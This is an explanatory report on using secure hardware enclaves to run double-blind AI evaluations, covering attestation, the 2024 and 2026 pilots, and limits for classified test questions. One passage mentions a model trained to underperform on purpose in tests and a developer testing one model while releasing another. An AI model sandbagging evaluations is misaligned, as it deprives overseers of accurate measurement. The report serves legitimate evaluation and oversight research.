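A secure enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops, so a cloud company's technician who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

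This protects a customer from the cloud company, but protecting two customers from each other takes more work. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, announces whose is larger and deletes both. One of them starts an enclave running the program, and both check that it is the right program before sending in their balances.

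A test of a model begins with a similar agreement. One side starts the enclave and pays for it, which lets that side switch it off but gives it no other privileges. Either side can upload a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents, so that the other can write code that will work with the real material.

Each side then requests proof of what software the enclave is running, a step called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the full set of fingerprints, and each side compares them with those of software it trusts. Each side also includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. A match shows only that the enclave is running the expected software. To check that the software is safe, someone has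 to read the source code, rebuild the software from it and get the same fingerprint.

If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. They also submit their code, and each reviews what the other has sent. The enclave runs the test only after both approve. It then releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand, and shuts down.

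The code can contain trade secrets too, so either side may black out parts of it. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. The other side can then approve the code without reading all of it.

Customers still have to trust that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer won't work together against them, and the lowest layers of the chip's software are closed. Researchers have also found several ways to attack earlier enclaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is uncertain how hard it would be to defeat such protections on existing hardware. It warns that developing trustworthy replacements could take several years if current chips have flaws that nobody can repair. After a break-in, a benchmark company could write new questions, but an intelligence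 agency couldn't replace its secrets that way. The agency also has to expect attacks from other intelligence agencies.

### The 2024 pilot with public stand-ins

OpenMined, the nonprofit that works with CAISI, develops PySyft, open-source software that manages the uploads and approvals in an enclave test. In 2024, OpenMined tried the method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately small test. It used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud.

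The partners wanted to know whether two organizations could agree on a test and run it without seeing each other's material. They did not publish a score for GPT-2. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the result took 71 seconds of that, about 4 percent. People spent the rest of the time reaching agreement, even though the test had only five rows of data and involved nothing secret.

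The partners left some information exposed. The researcher running the test could see the model's full internal design. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds that Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code, and describes the dataset as sensitive and hidden from Anthropic. Although the hiding was real, the test was a rehearsal. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that both the model and the biology data were public.

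### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

Two years later, a larger pilot used material that its partners wanted to keep private. On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google DeepMind's private models on private questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model from 2025. Google calls it "frontier class", which somewhat overstates its capabilities.

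The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered hazards including cyberattacks, self-harm, hate speech, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own private prompts, written to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

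The setup used a single H100 in Google's cloud, and an Intel processor encrypted the main memory. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers to the AILuminate prompts and graded them.

The technical report does not include scores or the number of prompts either evaluator used. It therefore shows that the partners completed the procedure, but not how safe the model was or how well the procedure would handle a large test.

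Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code or check all of it against the approved list, because rewriting the code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact version because Google builds it with private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

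These weaknesses matter more because Google owned both the model and the cloud. An enclave is supposed to let an evaluator use a machine without trusting its operator, but AVERI had to trust Google about some of the code, the operating system and the proof that the system was running as it should. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and a company running a public demonstration of secrecy has a strong reason not to cheat, but an agency with classified questions would want stronger assurance.

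The method must also work on much larger models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s to hold its weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues expect future tests to need clusters of many machines. In the 2024 pilot's report, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors in such a cluster could reveal private details of the model, and that researchers would have to study and fix this problem. For now, both teams consider the human work to be the slow part. Lawyers and engineers have to negotiate each test and review its code, while NVIDIA's encryption reduces computing speed by less than 5 percent.

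### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

The US government is studying the same software. On March 27, 2026, CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined on ways to test AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security, intellectual property and data protection as possible reasons for confidentiality. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and its successors, and CAISI expects the results to inform voluntary standards for measuring AI, including its effects on workers' productivity.

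The announcement does not name a model, a partner agency or a planned test. CAISI's own job is to run unclassified evaluations, so the agreement may do more to protect commercial benchmarks than state secrets. But CAISI already arranges other agencies' access to companies' models, and those agencies may have the greatest need to hide their questions.

### What an enclave could do for classified questions

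No published pilot appears to have used classified material. The 2024 test used public data, and the questions in Google's test were confidential but not government secrets. Isaac and colleagues suggest the method will be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has yet tested it in public.

An enclave would be most useful where a developer refuses to let its model leave its control. It would also let an agency reuse the same questions on several models, which matters if good questions are scarce. Hidden questions would make it harder for a developer to train its model to do badly on purpose, a danger that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises in proposing new hardware for such tests. Evaluators also worry that the developer will test one model and release another, and attestation could help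 with this. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype, tried on Meta's Llama 3.1, that publishes signed test results so users can check that they are talking to a model that passed. An agency could use the signatures without publishing the results.

Even with encryption, ISOO's notice would require an accredited system for classified questions, and a signed fingerprint from a chip does not accredit the system. In the cloud that NNSA used, an enclave would add protection for Anthropic's weights but much less for the questions, which were already on an approved system.

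The answers are harder to handle than the questions. A program inside the enclave can grade a multiple-choice test and release only the total score. It is much less reliable with a paragraph that is partly right or gives the correct fact in unexpected words. Even for unclassified prompts, AVERI had people grade the answers. A test of reconstruction would still need cleared graders.

The model's answer might also be secret. If the enclave sent it to the developer, uncleared engineers would receive it. If the enclave sent it only to the agency, the agency would need a system approved for secrets, and the developer would learn that its model had done something dangerous but not what, which would make the problem hard to fix. NNSA's list of indicators that it could share with Anthropic was one way to pass on part of what its experts knew.

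An enclave makes it safer to release a score on its own, because someone who has seen neither the questions nor the answers learns much less from it. But a high score could still encourage a foreign intelligence service to put its own questions to the model, if the public can use the model.

Good testing may also require more than a fixed list of questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that evaluators may need to train a model further or examine its internals. An enclave might allow this, but the two sides would have to agree on much more complicated code and on how much the evaluator could learn from it. Experts would also find it harder to follow up a promising answer with a new question, as NNSA's staff could, if both sides had to approve the code in advance.

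To rule out that the model had memorized a leak, the two sides would also have to bring its training data into the enclave, and developers guard that data closely. In Google's test, the enclave held the model's weights and the evaluators' prompts, but not the training data.
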